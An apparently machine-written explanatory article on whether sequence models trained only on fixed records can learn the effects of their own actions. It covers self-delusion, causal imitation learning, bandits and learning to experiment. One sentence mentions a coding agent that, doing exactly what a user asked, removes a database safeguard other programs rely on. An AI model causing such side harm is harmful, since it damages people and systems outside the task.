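# Whether sequence models trained only offline can learn the effects of their own actions

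## Observing an action and choosing one

A sequence model is a program that predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Language models, which predict the next piece of a text, are the best-known kind. The method works equally well on other records, such as the moves of a chess game, or a driver's steering and braking together with what the car's cameras showed. Such a model can also act. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a grandmaster's moves, which becomes a chess player if someone plays the moves it predicts.

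But the record shows what tends to follow an action when the grandmaster or the driver takes it. Once the model acts, it has to predict what follows when it takes the action itself, which can differ. Researchers disagree about whether a model can ever learn the effects of its own actions from a fixed record. The disagreement depends on an old distinction in the study of causes, between observing an action and choosing one.

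### The basic terms

A trajectory is the record of one run, listing each action and then the observation that followed it. The expert is the human or machine whose recorded actions the model learns to imitate.

Offline training uses a fixed set of trajectories and allows no new interaction, whereas online training includes trajectories that the model's own actions produced. The term "offline" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward. Under the definition in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learner must work out how its surroundings behave from the fixed data alone, but it is judged by how well it does when it acts. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main handicap is that the data don't show what would have followed the actions the recorded agent did not take, and the learner cannot try them to find out.

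The simplest way to turn a record into an agent is behavioural cloning, which means training a model to predict the expert's next action and then acting on its predictions. If π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s, training minimises the sum of −log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of situation and action. This formula includes neither rewards nor outcomes. Each term is zero if the model gave probability 1 to what the expert did, and it grows as that probability shrinks.

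Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, describe how this can go wrong in driving. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down when there may be ice, even if they cannot see any. A self-driving car that learns from their trajectories has the camera images but not the forecast. The ice is a hidden confounder, an unseen variable that influences both the expert's actions and what is observed afterwards. In the records, drivers go faster when the road is dry, so a car that happens to be driving fast may treat its own speed as a sign that there is no ice.

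### Two kinds of probability

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example of the same mistake. A model could learn from hospital records that leaving the hospital makes a person more likely to be healthy. That is a sound prediction about patients whom doctors have chosen to discharge, but it would be terrible advice for someone in intensive care.

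The prediction about discharged patients comes from conditioning, which treats an action as evidence about the circumstances that led to it. This is written P(o | a), the probability of observation o given that action a occurred. The advice requires intervening, written P(o | do(a)), which treats the action as set from outside and therefore as evidence only about its effects.

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines "do" as an operation on a causal model, which contains a function for each variable that determines its value from its causes. To compute the effect of do(x), one replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that, in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this means erasing every arrow into X. The arrows out of X remain, so X still affects the variables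 it causes.

If u stands for the hidden confounder, the two probabilities are:

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | a, u) × P(u | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | a, u) × P(u)

Both sums average the chance of o when the action is a and the hidden variable is u over the possible values of u, but they use different weights. Conditioning weights each value of u by its probability given the action, while intervening weights it by its overall probability. The formulas give the same number when the action carries no information about u. Madapathi (2026) points out in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that, for an agent that sees the full state of its surroundings, an ordinary model can learn the effects of actions from logged interactions if nothing unobserved drives both action and outcome and the logs cover the relevant actions and states.

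### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, reduces the difficulty to a game with a single move. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of many such games. Each record gives the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

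Write θ for the box that holds the prize, a for the box that the player opens and o for what the player finds. Three facts fix the game:

- P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2.
- P(a | θ) is 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise, because the expert always opens the right box.
- P(o = prize | θ, a) is 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise, because the prize is only in one place.

Suppose first that the model merely watches. Before the expert moves, the chance that the expert will open box 1 is the average over the two arrangements:

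P(a = 1) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Then the expert opens box 1. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the prize is there:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) × P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

The expert's choice has given the location away. The chance of a prize follows by averaging over the two locations with these new weights:

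P(o = prize | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The same steps give 1 for box 2. As a forecast of what the expert will find, this is exactly right.

When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is. Its best prediction of the expert's move is 1/2 for each box, so it picks one at random. The pick then enters the model's input where the expert's choice used to be, with nothing to mark the difference. The same calculation as before gives a prize with probability 1 whichever box the model picked, but the box holds the prize in only half of all games.

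The correct calculation replaces the expert's rule P(a | θ) with the rule that really produced the move. That rule is a random pick that ignores θ. Call its probability q. Bayes' rule now gives

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × 1/2) / (q × 1/2 + q × 1/2) = 1/2

The q cancels. A random pick is equally likely wherever the prize is, and so it leaves the odds on the location where they were. Averaging with these unchanged weights gives

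P(o = prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

One can read both answers off a list of everything that can happen, with the share of games in which it does:

| Prize in | Box opened | Found | Share when the expert picks | Share when the model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 1 | Prize | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Box 1 | Box 2 | Frog | 0 | 1/4 |
| Box 2 | Box 1 | Frog | 0 | 1/4 |
| Box 2 | Box 2 | Prize | 1/2 | 1/4 |

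Every game in which the expert opens box 1 ends with a prize, but only half of those in which the model opens it do. The model mistakenly treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, and others call it auto-suggestive or causal delusion.

The error also occurs when the expert is imperfect. If the expert opens the right box nine times in ten, the same calculation gives P(o = prize | a) = 0.9, while P(o = prize | do(a)) is still 1/2.

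The difference between conditioning and intervening depends on the prize's location being hidden. If the prize is in a glass box, the model observes θ before it moves, both in training and in play. A model that copies the expert then opens the right box and correctly predicts a prize. Conditioning and intervening agree, P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a)), because the action reveals nothing more about a location that is already visible. Ortega and colleagues point out that many real tasks are close to this case, because the observations are often rich enough to reveal facts that would otherwise be hidden.

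They also warn that working out the effect of an intervention, written "do", requires knowing what causes what. If the game were changed so that a host waited for the player to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the records would look the same as before, with a prize in every opened box, but the correct value of P(o = prize | do(a)) would now be 1.

### Where the idea came from

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had worked out the principle about a decade earlier, in two papers that appeared in print in 2010. They studied adaptive control, the problem of controlling a system whose behaviour the designer does not fully know. The designer has a list of possible worlds and a good controller for each, but does not know which world is real. In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, Ortega and Braun (2009) started from the natural solution, in which the agent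 assigns a probability to each world and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action and every observation. To choose an action, the agent draws a world at random according to these probabilities and does what that world's controller would do.

Treating an agent's own actions as evidence fails because the agent produced them, so they give it no new information. In one analogy, a statistician fits a model to some data and uses it to simulate more. She would never treat the simulated data as new evidence. But if the source of the original data responds to her simulation with new data, she can't discard the simulation, because the new data makes sense only as a response to it. The correct update uses the probability of the new data given the simulated data and leaves out the probability of the simulated data itself, which is the same as treating the simulated data as an intervention.

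They also ran a toy test with two worlds. In one, the right controller outputs a 1 nine times in ten and the environment returns a 1 six times in ten. In the other, 0 and 1 are swapped. Each of the naive agent's own actions shifts its odds between the worlds by a factor of nine, and each observation shifts them by a factor of only 1.5. In simulation, the naive agent sometimes settled on the wrong world, while the agent that learned from observations alone always settled on the right one. In the companion paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) proved that under mild conditions an agent that learns from observations alone comes to behave like the expert best suited to its environment.

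All this assumed that a designer could list the possible worlds, but neural networks learn from examples and contain no such list. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) extended the rule to networks with memory by having the network act during training while an expert policy supplied the right answers. A year later, Rezende and colleagues found the same fault in models used for planning, where anything the acting agent sees but the model does not becomes a confounder. Ortega and colleagues then applied the argument to large sequence models in the 2021 DeepMind report. They wrote that learning to act was an open problem when only the demonstrations remain and there is no expert to ask.

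### Three questions in one

Companies now sell sequence models as agents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, Meta's Muse shops, fills in forms and sends email, while OpenAI's Dots keep research going and carry out recurring jobs. Both are consumer products, and Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened Dots to more of its users in December 2026. Actions like these can cause harm elsewhere, as in Madapathi's example of a coding agent that changes a database exactly as the user asked and in doing so removes a safeguard that other programs rely on. The language models underneath such products were first trained on text by people who knew a good deal that they never wrote down. Developers then commonly train them further on the models' own output, and what that later stage adds matters a great deal in practice.

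The question of whether offline training can teach a model "the effects of its actions" combines at least three questions, and a model can succeed on one but fail on another.

Can a sequence model trained only offline learn to predict the effects of its own actions? In the box game, it would have to predict a 1/2 chance of a prize after its own pick.

A model can mispredict the effects of its actions and still act well. The deluded model in the box game plays as well as any player who cannot see the prize, since every such player wins half the time, and the game ends before its wrong prediction can do damage. In longer games, such an error can affect later choices. The driving model treats its own speed as proof that the road is dry, and in a gambling task with five slot machines, Ortega and colleagues saw an imitator keep repeating its early choices.

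A planner can choose badly when its model leaves out information that influenced the recorded actions. Rezende and colleagues imagine a forest where a visitor is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0, while staying at home gives 0.6. The recorded visitor mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. A model trained on the actions and rewards, but not on which bear was present, therefore predicts a reward of nearly 1 for going to the forest and hugging. A planner that uses this model goes to the forest, although hugging whichever bear appears gives an average reward of only 0.25, less than staying at home.

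Correct predictions do not guarantee good decisions either. If staying at home is not an option, a visitor who follows a model with the correct average rewards (0.25 for hugging, 0 for running) would hug every bear, while a visitor who looks before deciding earns 0.5. Still, the two abilities are connected. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process behind its data, whatever its training or design.

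A model trained only offline may still be able to learn how to discover the effects of its actions by experiment once training is over. For example, the box-picker might get a second turn with the same boxes. If it opened box 1 on its first turn and found a frog, that result is now part of its input and shows where the prize is. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares this kind of learning to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook on past experiments and then successfully running new ones. The model would have to learn a way of investigating from its offline training, and it could then find out what a particular action does by trying it, even if it didn't know when training ended.

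## The case that expert records are not enough

The argument that expert records are not enough is strongest for prediction, where a short proof supports it. The proof compares two games that produce the same expert records but differ in what happens when the model plays.

### Two games with the same records

In the one-prize game, one box holds a prize and the other holds a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. In the two-prize game, both boxes hold prizes and the expert picks one at random. In both games, every record consists of the box the expert opened and a prize, and each box appears in half the records.

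| | One-prize game | Two-prize game |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records with box 1 and a prize | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of records with box 2 and a prize | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of records with a frog | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a prize when the model picks | 1/2 | 1 |

Because the records are the same in both games, a training method that uses only these records returns the same model in both. (If the method uses random numbers, any given model is equally likely in both games.) If the model gives probability p to finding a prize after its own pick, it is off by |p − 1/2| in the one-prize game and by 1 − p in the two-prize game. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more.

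An ordinary sequence model trained on these records predicts p = 1, which is right in the two-prize game but off by 1/2 in the one-prize game. A cautious answer of 3/4 would be off by 1/4 in both. No increase in model size or number of records would help. Knowing the order of events doesn't help either, because the boxes are filled before the expert moves in both games.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, states the contradiction in its general form. A formula that depends only on the observed probabilities would have to return two different answers for one input. Thomas uses this against the idea that models converge on a single picture of reality as they grow and take in more data. Even if they do, that picture summarises observations, and different causal processes can produce the same observations. Thomas also concludes that a lack of theory, not data, holds back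 general AI. The proof does not establish this much larger claim, because real training data can contain more than passive observation.

The proof applies only to records that come with no information about how they were produced. Anyone who knows that the expert had looked inside the boxes can tell the two games apart, and so can anyone who opens a box at random and finds a frog.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

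The box games are a small instance of a general result about causal questions. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, set out the three layers into which the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions:

- Seeing, or P(y | x): what does a symptom tell us about a disease?
- Doing, or P(y | do(x)): if I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?
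- Imagining: I took an aspirin and my headache went away, but would it have gone anyway?

A hypothetical drug shows how much the first two layers can differ. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Of these people, 95% have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the others. Every resistant patient who takes it survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

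In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survived, compared with 32% of untreated patients. Yet if officials gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The doctors were good at choosing whom to treat, so a model that predicts survival from treatment overestimates the drug's effect.

The third layer concerns how particular past cases would have turned out if someone had acted differently. Of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken the drug. No experiment could measure this directly, because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

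In this example, the records can still give the right answer if they include blood pressure. We can compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, then average the results, weighting each blood pressure by how common it is. This gives 25% and 40%. But it works only because the doctors' decisions depend on nothing else that affects survival, and we have to know that from somewhere other than the records.

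Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such outside knowledge is almost always necessary. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem holds that, for almost every causal model, data from one layer leave some questions at the next layer open. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions are as rare as hitting exactly 1/2 when drawing a random number between 0 and 1. In all other models, observation leaves at least one effect undetermined, though it may determine others. More computing power or more data from the same layer does not change this.

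Training a neural network to match observations almost never guarantees that it will correctly predict the effects of interventions, even if the network is large enough to approximate any function. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved this in *The Causal-Neural Connection* for causal models that use one network to compute each variable from its causes and some random noise. They also proved that such a model can represent any causal process over finitely many variables with finitely many values, including what happens under every intervention. But other models of the same kind can fit the observations equally well and give different answers about interventions. In the box games, a network for the one-prize game and a network for the two-prize game would both fit the records perfectly.

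### What it takes to match the expert

A model can mispredict the effects of its actions and still play as well as its information allows, so these theorems do not settle whether imitation works. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim took up that question in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), which first appeared in 2020. Douglas and colleagues credit them with describing self-delusion before the DeepMind report did.

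Their opening example uses drone footage of motorway traffic. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the human driver uses. In a simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1. Let z stand for what the footage shows and l for the tail light, and suppose that all four combinations of their values are equally common. The right action is 1 if z and l are equal and 0 if they differ. The driver sees both and always chooses the right action, earning a reward of 1.

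From the air, the driver's actions look like coin tosses, whatever the value of z. A model that clones the driver perfectly therefore acts at random, and its average reward is 0.5. No other rule based on z does better, because z carries no information about the tail light.

Zhang and colleagues call an expert's performance imitable if the records and a diagram of what causes what determine a policy that does as well as the expert in every causal model that fits the diagram. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the agent can see. They show that imitation fails if two models fit the diagram and produce the same records, but no single policy matches the expert in both. It fails even if there is only one model in which no policy can match the expert. The one-prize game is such a model, since its expert always wins and an uninformed player wins half the time.

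They also prove when imitation succeeds. If the model sees everything that goes into the expert's decision, and no hidden variable influences that decision, then behavioural cloning matches the expert. If the model sees less, imitation can still succeed if the diagram passes a test. The test removes the arrows from the action to its effects, then looks for a set of visible variables that, once held fixed, eliminates every remaining association between action and reward. If such a set exists, copying how the expert's actions depend on it matches the expert's performance. If none exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee success. The drone example fails the test because the tail light connects the driver's action to the reward and no visible variable blocks the connection.

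A model may therefore do worse if it uses more of the record. In another driving example, the drone also sees when a car on the left brakes. The tail light ahead influences both the left car and the driver, but not the reward. The weather, which is hidden, influences both the left car's braking and the reward. A policy based only on the speed of the car in front passes the test, but adding the left car's braking creates a misleading link between action and reward. Zhang and colleagues trained both versions on synthetic data and measured how far each one's reward distribution was from the expert's. The distance was 0.0018 for the policy that ignored the left car and 0.2937 for the one that used it.

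Matching the expert and predicting the effects of actions are separate problems. If a model has all the information the expert used but the records leave out the reward, it can match the expert by copying, even though it cannot predict the reward it will get. Conversely, a model may be able to predict the effect of every policy open to it, yet none of those policies may reach the expert's level because the expert's success depended on information the model lacks.

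The numbers in the records sometimes make it possible to match the expert in a case that the diagram alone rules out. Suppose a hidden variable influences both the action and the outcome, but the action affects the outcome only through a visible intermediate step that the hidden variable does not directly affect. The records then show how the action changes the intermediate step, and comparing cases with the same action shows how that step changes the outcome. Combining the two gives the effect of the action. In an example of this kind from Zhang and colleagues, the expert succeeds 82% of the time, and so does a policy of always taking one particular action. By the same figures, a clone that copied how often the expert took each action would succeed only 70% of the time.

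These results all concern a single decision. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to a series of decisions and proves that the extended test is also necessary and sufficient. In a series, however, a wrong inference from one action can influence the next.

### A gambling task with five machines

Ortega and colleagues locate the difficulty in how the model updates its beliefs about the hidden variable θ. After an action a and an observation o, the two possible updates are:

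P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means that one computes the right-hand side for every value of θ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were the true value. This factor belongs in the calculation only when the expert, not the model, chose the action. The upper formula gains one such factor for every past action, so the error can build up over a longer run.

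They illustrate this with a multi-armed bandit, a task named after the slot machine. The best of five machines, or arms, pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. At the start, each arm is equally likely to be the best. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. The model sees the pulls and the payouts.

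Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. This failure is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best arm as it is if any one other arm, say arm 4, is the best (0.25 against 0.75), so it should multiply the odds of arm 3 over arm 4 by 1/3. A model that treats its pull as an intervention makes only this update. A model that conditions on the pull also treats it as evidence that arm 3 is the best, because the expert would have been six times as likely to pull arm 3 in that case (0.6 against 0.1). It therefore multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2.

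A failed pull therefore makes arm 3 look better. For someone watching the expert that would be correct, since an expert's choice of an arm is stronger evidence than one failure to pay out. But the model had no reason to pick arm 3. If it keeps pulling that arm and keeps losing, the probability that arm 3 is the best develops like this:

| Failed pulls of arm 3 | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
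| 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/37 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/109 |

These beliefs also determine the next pull. The model predicts that the expert will pull arm 3 with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × P(arm 3 is the best), and it acts on that prediction. After one failure, the chance that it pulls arm 3 again rises from 0.20 to about 0.27 under conditioning but falls to about 0.14 under intervention.

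Ortega and colleagues published three runs of twenty pulls for each kind of update, labelling the best arm as arm 1:

| Treatment of past actions | Arms pulled, in order |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | 34333 33333 33333 33333 |
| Conditioning | 21212 11111 11111 11111 |
| Conditioning | 55222 25241 22222 22225 |
| Intervening | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| Intervening | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| Intervening | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

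Under conditioning, the model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In the first, it never tried arm 1 and pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although arm 3 gave a reward only about a quarter of the time. Under intervening, it tried several arms and came to favour arm 1 in every run.

Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, and they fit the stated rules poorly. Under those rules, even a model that was certain about the best arm would pull it only 60% of the time, as the expert does, so the chance of eighteen pulls of arm 3 in a row would be at most 0.6^18, or about 1 in 10,000. The published runs probably came from an expert that favored the best arm more strongly than the one described. The direction of the effect still follows from the formulas, but the runs aren't a reliable measure of its size.

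### Why intervening leads to exploration

The correct policy in the bandit turns out to be an established method. To choose its next action, the model needs the expert's likely action, averaged over what it believes about θ:

P(next a | do(past a), past o) = Σ P(next a | θ) × P(θ | do(past a), past o)

The model can draw an action with these probabilities by picking a value of θ at random, according to its current probabilities for θ, and then doing what the expert would do if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing using a good option against searching for a better one. Ortega and Braun's earlier controller chose its actions the same way.

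The policy keeps trying an arm that might still be the best, and each failure makes it less likely to try that arm again. Ortega and colleagues note that this policy converges to the expert's under broad conditions. A model that conditions on its own actions also picks a θ and copies the expert, but its earlier pulls have distorted the beliefs it picks from. Pulling an arm early makes the model more likely to pull it again, whether or not the arm gave a reward.

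Reinforcement learning usually avoids this error by default. Its practitioners treat an action as a setting that the learner chooses, so their formulas don't include P(a | θ), the probability of the action under each hypothesis. A sequence model receives actions and observations in one stream and learns to predict both, so it does include this factor.

### Why a record cannot replace the teacher

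Ortega and colleagues found a way to train a network to intervene, which they call counterfactual teaching. The model acts during training, and an expert who knows θ then gives the action it would have taken at that point. They argue that offline recordings of the expert cannot replace an expert who responds to the model's actions during training.

Suppose we try it with a recorded game in which arm 3 is the best, though the record doesn't include that fact. The record is enough for the first step, in which the model predicts the first pull and the training program compares that prediction with the expert's pull of arm 3. Next the model has to make its own pull, and it picks arm 5. The record shows what arm 3 paid, but not what arm 5 would have paid or what the expert would have done after seeing that result.

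Training the model on games continued from another record that begins with a pull of arm 5 would teach it the same false lesson as before, that the arms it picks tend to be good ones. This is because the expert who made that pull probably had a reason for it. Among records that begin with arm 5, arm 5 is the best in 60%, so the first pull pays out with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. When the model picks arm 5 with no information about which arm is best, the correct probability is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. In the game the model was supposed to be playing, where arm 3 is the best, it is 0.25.

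More data does not remove the problem. Even if the collection contained every possible sequence of pulls and payouts, how often each one appeared would reflect the expert's knowledge rather than how often an uninformed player would produce it. Ortega and colleagues conclude that one has to add assumptions about the hidden variable, such as a list of its possible values. In 2021 they did not know how to build such assumptions into a network's training.

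This argument proves less than the one about the box games. It shows that one training method fails when the expert is absent, so other methods might still work. The box-game argument rules out every method, but only for a game with a single move and when nothing is assumed about the records. A record of twenty pulls by one expert on one set of machines contains more clues about the hidden variable than a record of one move.

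Douglas and colleagues restated the negative view in 2024, using a stock trader's private knowledge as the example instead of the box-opener's. They stress that self-delusion differs from most failures in machine learning because the model already predicts its training data as well as possible, so a larger model would have no remaining error to reduce.

### Exceptions and recent replies

Ortega and colleagues do not claim that every sequence model will delude itself. Conditioning on actions does no harm without a hidden confounder, and little harm if the observations soon reveal the hidden variable. In the second case, the factors for the observations outweigh those for the actions, so conditioning on the actions leads to nearly the same beliefs as treating them as interventions. The beliefs differ most when observations are vague and the model cannot gather more of them.

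It may be impossible to tell from the records whether a task is one of these exceptions. In the two-prize game, the expert picks at random, so there is no hidden confounder and an ordinary sequence model predicts correctly. The one-prize game produces exactly the same records but has a hidden confounder.

More recently, researchers have mostly accepted the negative result and looked for assumptions under which it no longer holds. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) agree that recovering the expert's policy from fixed demonstrations is generally impossible without further assumptions. They distinguish hidden variables that the expert observes from those the expert does not. In their example of airline ticket pricing, the people who set the prices know about seasons and special events that are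 missing from the data. Changes in operating costs also affect the final prices, but the people setting them don't observe those changes and the data don't record them.

Their method addresses the noise that costs introduce into the recorded prices. It assumes that this noise is simply added to the expert's intended price, averages out to zero, and is unrelated to the noise from k steps earlier. Under these assumptions, averaging the recorded prices over cases with the same history up to k steps ago cancels the noise and leaves the best estimate of the intended price that the history allows. The method needs no new interaction. In simulated tasks, it outperformed earlier methods for imitation with hidden confounders.

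The seasons and events are harder. Shao and colleagues state that the expert's private knowledge remains unidentifiable, and they aim only for the best guess from the history, which they define to include past actions. Once the model sets the prices, it therefore uses its own earlier prices as evidence about the season, the same mistake the imitator makes in the bandit.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested imitation on much larger problems, in which simulated robots walk through mazes. In one maze, the expert controlling an ant-like robot knows which way the robot's body faces. The imitator does not, but it has a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, so an ordinary imitator learns to turn by the compass. When the wind changes, the imitator walks into walls. The methods that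 ignored hidden confounders had success rates near zero in these mazes. Tagor and colleagues designed the mazes to contain this problem, so the results do not show how common it is elsewhere.

The two new methods reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average. They used a causal diagram to decide which readings to ignore, but they also trained on the robot's own movements, so they were not purely offline. A simpler method used the diagram and only cloned the recorded behaviour. The test for exact imitation fails here because the expert's choices depend on a direction the imitator does not observe, but the clone still reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze. It fell to 71% in a large maze, and to 31% with a humanoid robot that needed more than a thousand steps to reach the goal, as small errors added up and took it to places the expert had never been.

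## The case that records of experiments are enough

The experts' records in the one-prize game and the gambling task are misleading because the experts had information before they moved that was not available to the model. Ordinary training on a fixed record can work if the demonstrator starts with no information that the model lacks and has to find things out by trying them.

Suppose the box game has two turns with the same boxes, and the demonstrator has no idea where the prize is. It opens a box at random. If it finds the prize, it opens that box again, and if it finds the frog, it opens the other one. Four records occur equally often:

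| First box | Found | Second box | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Prize | Box 1 | Prize |
| Box 1 | Frog | Box 2 | Prize |
| Box 2 | Prize | Box 2 | Prize |
| Box 2 | Frog | Box 1 | Prize |

A sequence model trained on these records learns that a first pick finds the prize half the time, which is true of its own first pick too. It also learns to stay after a prize and switch after a frog, so it always wins the second turn. The records now differ from those of the two-prize game, in which nobody ever finds a frog.

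### When an action carries no secret

The update rule from the gambling task shows why this works. Write h for the history, meaning all earlier actions and observations. If the demonstrator chooses by looking only at h, perhaps with some randomness, then P(a | θ, h) = P(a | h). A model that conditions on the action then updates its beliefs like this:

P(θ | h, a, o) ∝ P(θ | h) × P(a | h) × P(o | θ, h, a)

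The middle factor is the same for every value of θ, so rescaling the results to add up to 1 removes it and leaves the update for an intervention. If the recorded gambler had not known at the start which machine was best, a failed pull of arm 3 would correctly multiply the odds of arm 3 over arm 4 by 1/3 instead of 2.

The demonstrator's choices must therefore depend only on what the model also sees. The demonstrator can learn a great deal, as long as it learns it from what is in the record. This is consistent with the impossibility argument, which concerns experts whose knowledge came from outside the record.

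### Learning to experiment from other agents' experiments

Lampinen and colleagues accept that a model can learn only correlations from observation alone, but they point out that a fixed dataset can also record other agents' interventions and the results. For example, the findings in a scientific paper are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads it.

The argument assumes that in every record, an expert sets each variable of a system in turn, observes what happens, and then uses the findings to reach a goal. First, the experiments follow a fixed routine, which the model can easily copy even on a system that is new to it. Second, once the model has carried out the routine, its input contains all the information it needs to work out how the system behaves, so in principle it can choose well. Whether a trained network does so on unfamiliar systems has to be tested.

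The first experiment used five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph, with new link strengths and noise levels. The model had five steps to explore. At each step it could set one variable to 4 or −4, and it saw the values of all five before and after. It then received a goal, such as maximising E, and had to choose which variable to set and in which direction. The model learned by behavioural cloning from an expert that started from a random variable, worked through the rest in order, and then took the best action for the goal.

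In the training data, D never influenced E, directly or indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlated. In the tests, the strongest influence on E ran through D. In one version, D itself was the best variable to set, which had never been true for this goal in training. Each variable had its own place in the input and its own actions, so the network's design did not build in the assumption that a pattern seen between A and B might also hold between D and E.

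The model still earned close to the maximum reward. Simpler rules can also earn a fair amount in this task, so Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four of them:

- Repeat whichever experiment gave the goal variable its highest value.
- Repeat the experiment that changed the goal variable most, in the opposite direction if it lowered it.
- Set the variable with the steepest statistical relationship to the goal variable.
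- Do the same after controlling for the other variables.

The model's choices matched the best action significantly more often than they matched any of these rules, on both familiar and unfamiliar graphs. When every effect was linear, the simple rules did better, but the model still led by a smaller margin.

In further tests, models did much worse if they could only watch the variables fluctuate during the exploration phase, and worse still if they had no exploration phase. The variety of the training data also mattered. The main experiment allowed 1,277 graph structures in training. With 428, the model still coped with some new structures, but with 195 it did poorly and got worse as it overfitted. A model trained on linear graphs earned over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

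Setting every variable in turn would be impractical in a system with thousands of them, and real scientists use what they know to decide what to test. A second version therefore had ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, and a cue marked which five. The expert experimented only on those. The model soon learned to handle sets of five that never occurred in training, setting each relevant variable once, leaving the others alone, and then using the results to reach the goal. It could not have done this by copying a fixed routine, because the variables it had to set changed with the cue.

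### Objects, wands and explanations

In both of these tasks, the model reads the variables directly. In a harder set of tasks, it sees only an image of a room containing objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the model earns a reward for picking up an object that is unique in one of these features, but it isn't told which feature. During the first three trials, it can use a magic wand to change an object's features. For example, it could make one object the only square, pick it up, and learn from the reward whether shape is the relevant feature. On the last trial, it has no wand and must choose among several objects, each unique in a different feature.

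The demonstrator tests colour, shape and texture in that order until one of them earns a reward, so its choices depend only on results that the model is also given. Models trained on its records did as well with combinations of features absent from training as with familiar ones. They also handled a harder arrangement, in which changing one object makes a different object unique, so that picking up the changed object is always wrong. All three features were arranged this way in the test, though never more than two at once in training.

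During training, these models also had to predict short explanations in English, for example that the hidden feature was shape and that this object was the only square one. Without this extra task they learned much less well, even though the demonstrator's actions were the same.

Explanations had a more surprising effect in a related task without a wand. In the training data, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the actions and rewards could not show which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained separate groups of models to predict explanations that mentioned only shape, only colour or only texture, then tested the models with objects that were each unique in just one feature. Each group chose the object that was unique in the feature its explanations had mentioned.

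Earlier work had found this effect in agents that learned by acting, and here it appeared in a model trained on fixed data. Explanations can thus supply information missing from the actions. When written by someone who knows the answer, they are one way to build in the assumptions about the hidden variable that Ortega and colleagues did not know how to add. But the model cannot check whether the explanations are true. The same actions and rewards led to three different behaviours depending on the text, so a false explanation would presumably have influenced the model as much as a true one.

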